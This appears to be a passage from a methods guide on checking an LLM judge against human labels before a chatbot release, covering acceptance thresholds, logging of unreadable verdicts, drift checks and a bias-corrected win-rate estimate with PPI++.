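The first three limits follow Usami and colleagues, who require at most 1% invalid output, a false-preference rate below 5% and a success rate above 75%. They describe the last two as working values, so a team with more at stake should set stricter ones. One false preference among 100 identical pairs is compatible with a true rate of up to 4.7%, and two are compatible with a rate of up to 6.2%. For the success rate, 83 correct choices out of 100 are just enough to put the lower 95% limit above 75%.

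Evaluation software should log every verdict it can't read. In an experiment on debates between judges, Yang and colleagues' software recorded unreadable first-round verdicts as votes for answer A and kept no count of them. Accuracy rose by up to 32 points during the debates, but without that count nobody can tell how much of the rise was real.

The anchor limit assumes that resending a prompt changes 4% of verdicts. At that rate, nine or more changes would occur by chance in about 2% of checks. If a judge had changed 15% of its verdicts, the check would catch it about 97% of the time. If resending changes more than 4% of verdicts, the limit has to be higher.

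Human labeling takes the most time. Feng and colleagues' annotators took 7 to 10 minutes per pair, so 300 pairs could take one person 37 to 52 hours, though support answers may be quicker to read. Annotators must not know which version produced which answer.

Suppose the judge agrees with 85% of the human votes for the new version and 80% of those for the old one. J is then 0.65, which passes. The judge gives the new version 56% of the wins on the 1,000 questions, and the error-rate formula corrects this to (0.56 + 0.80 − 1) / 0.65 = 55.4%, with a margin of about 8 points. The margin would be 5.6 points with the 300 human labels alone and about 4.6 with PPI++, which combines those labels with the judge's verdicts. If PPI++ also puts the new version at 55.4%, the interval is about 51% to 60%, which narrowly supports a release.

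If J is below 0.5, using the judge would narrow the margin of error from human labels alone by less than a tenth, so the team might as well rely only on the labels. The team will need new labels for the next version of the chatbot, because the judge may make different mistakes on that version's answers.
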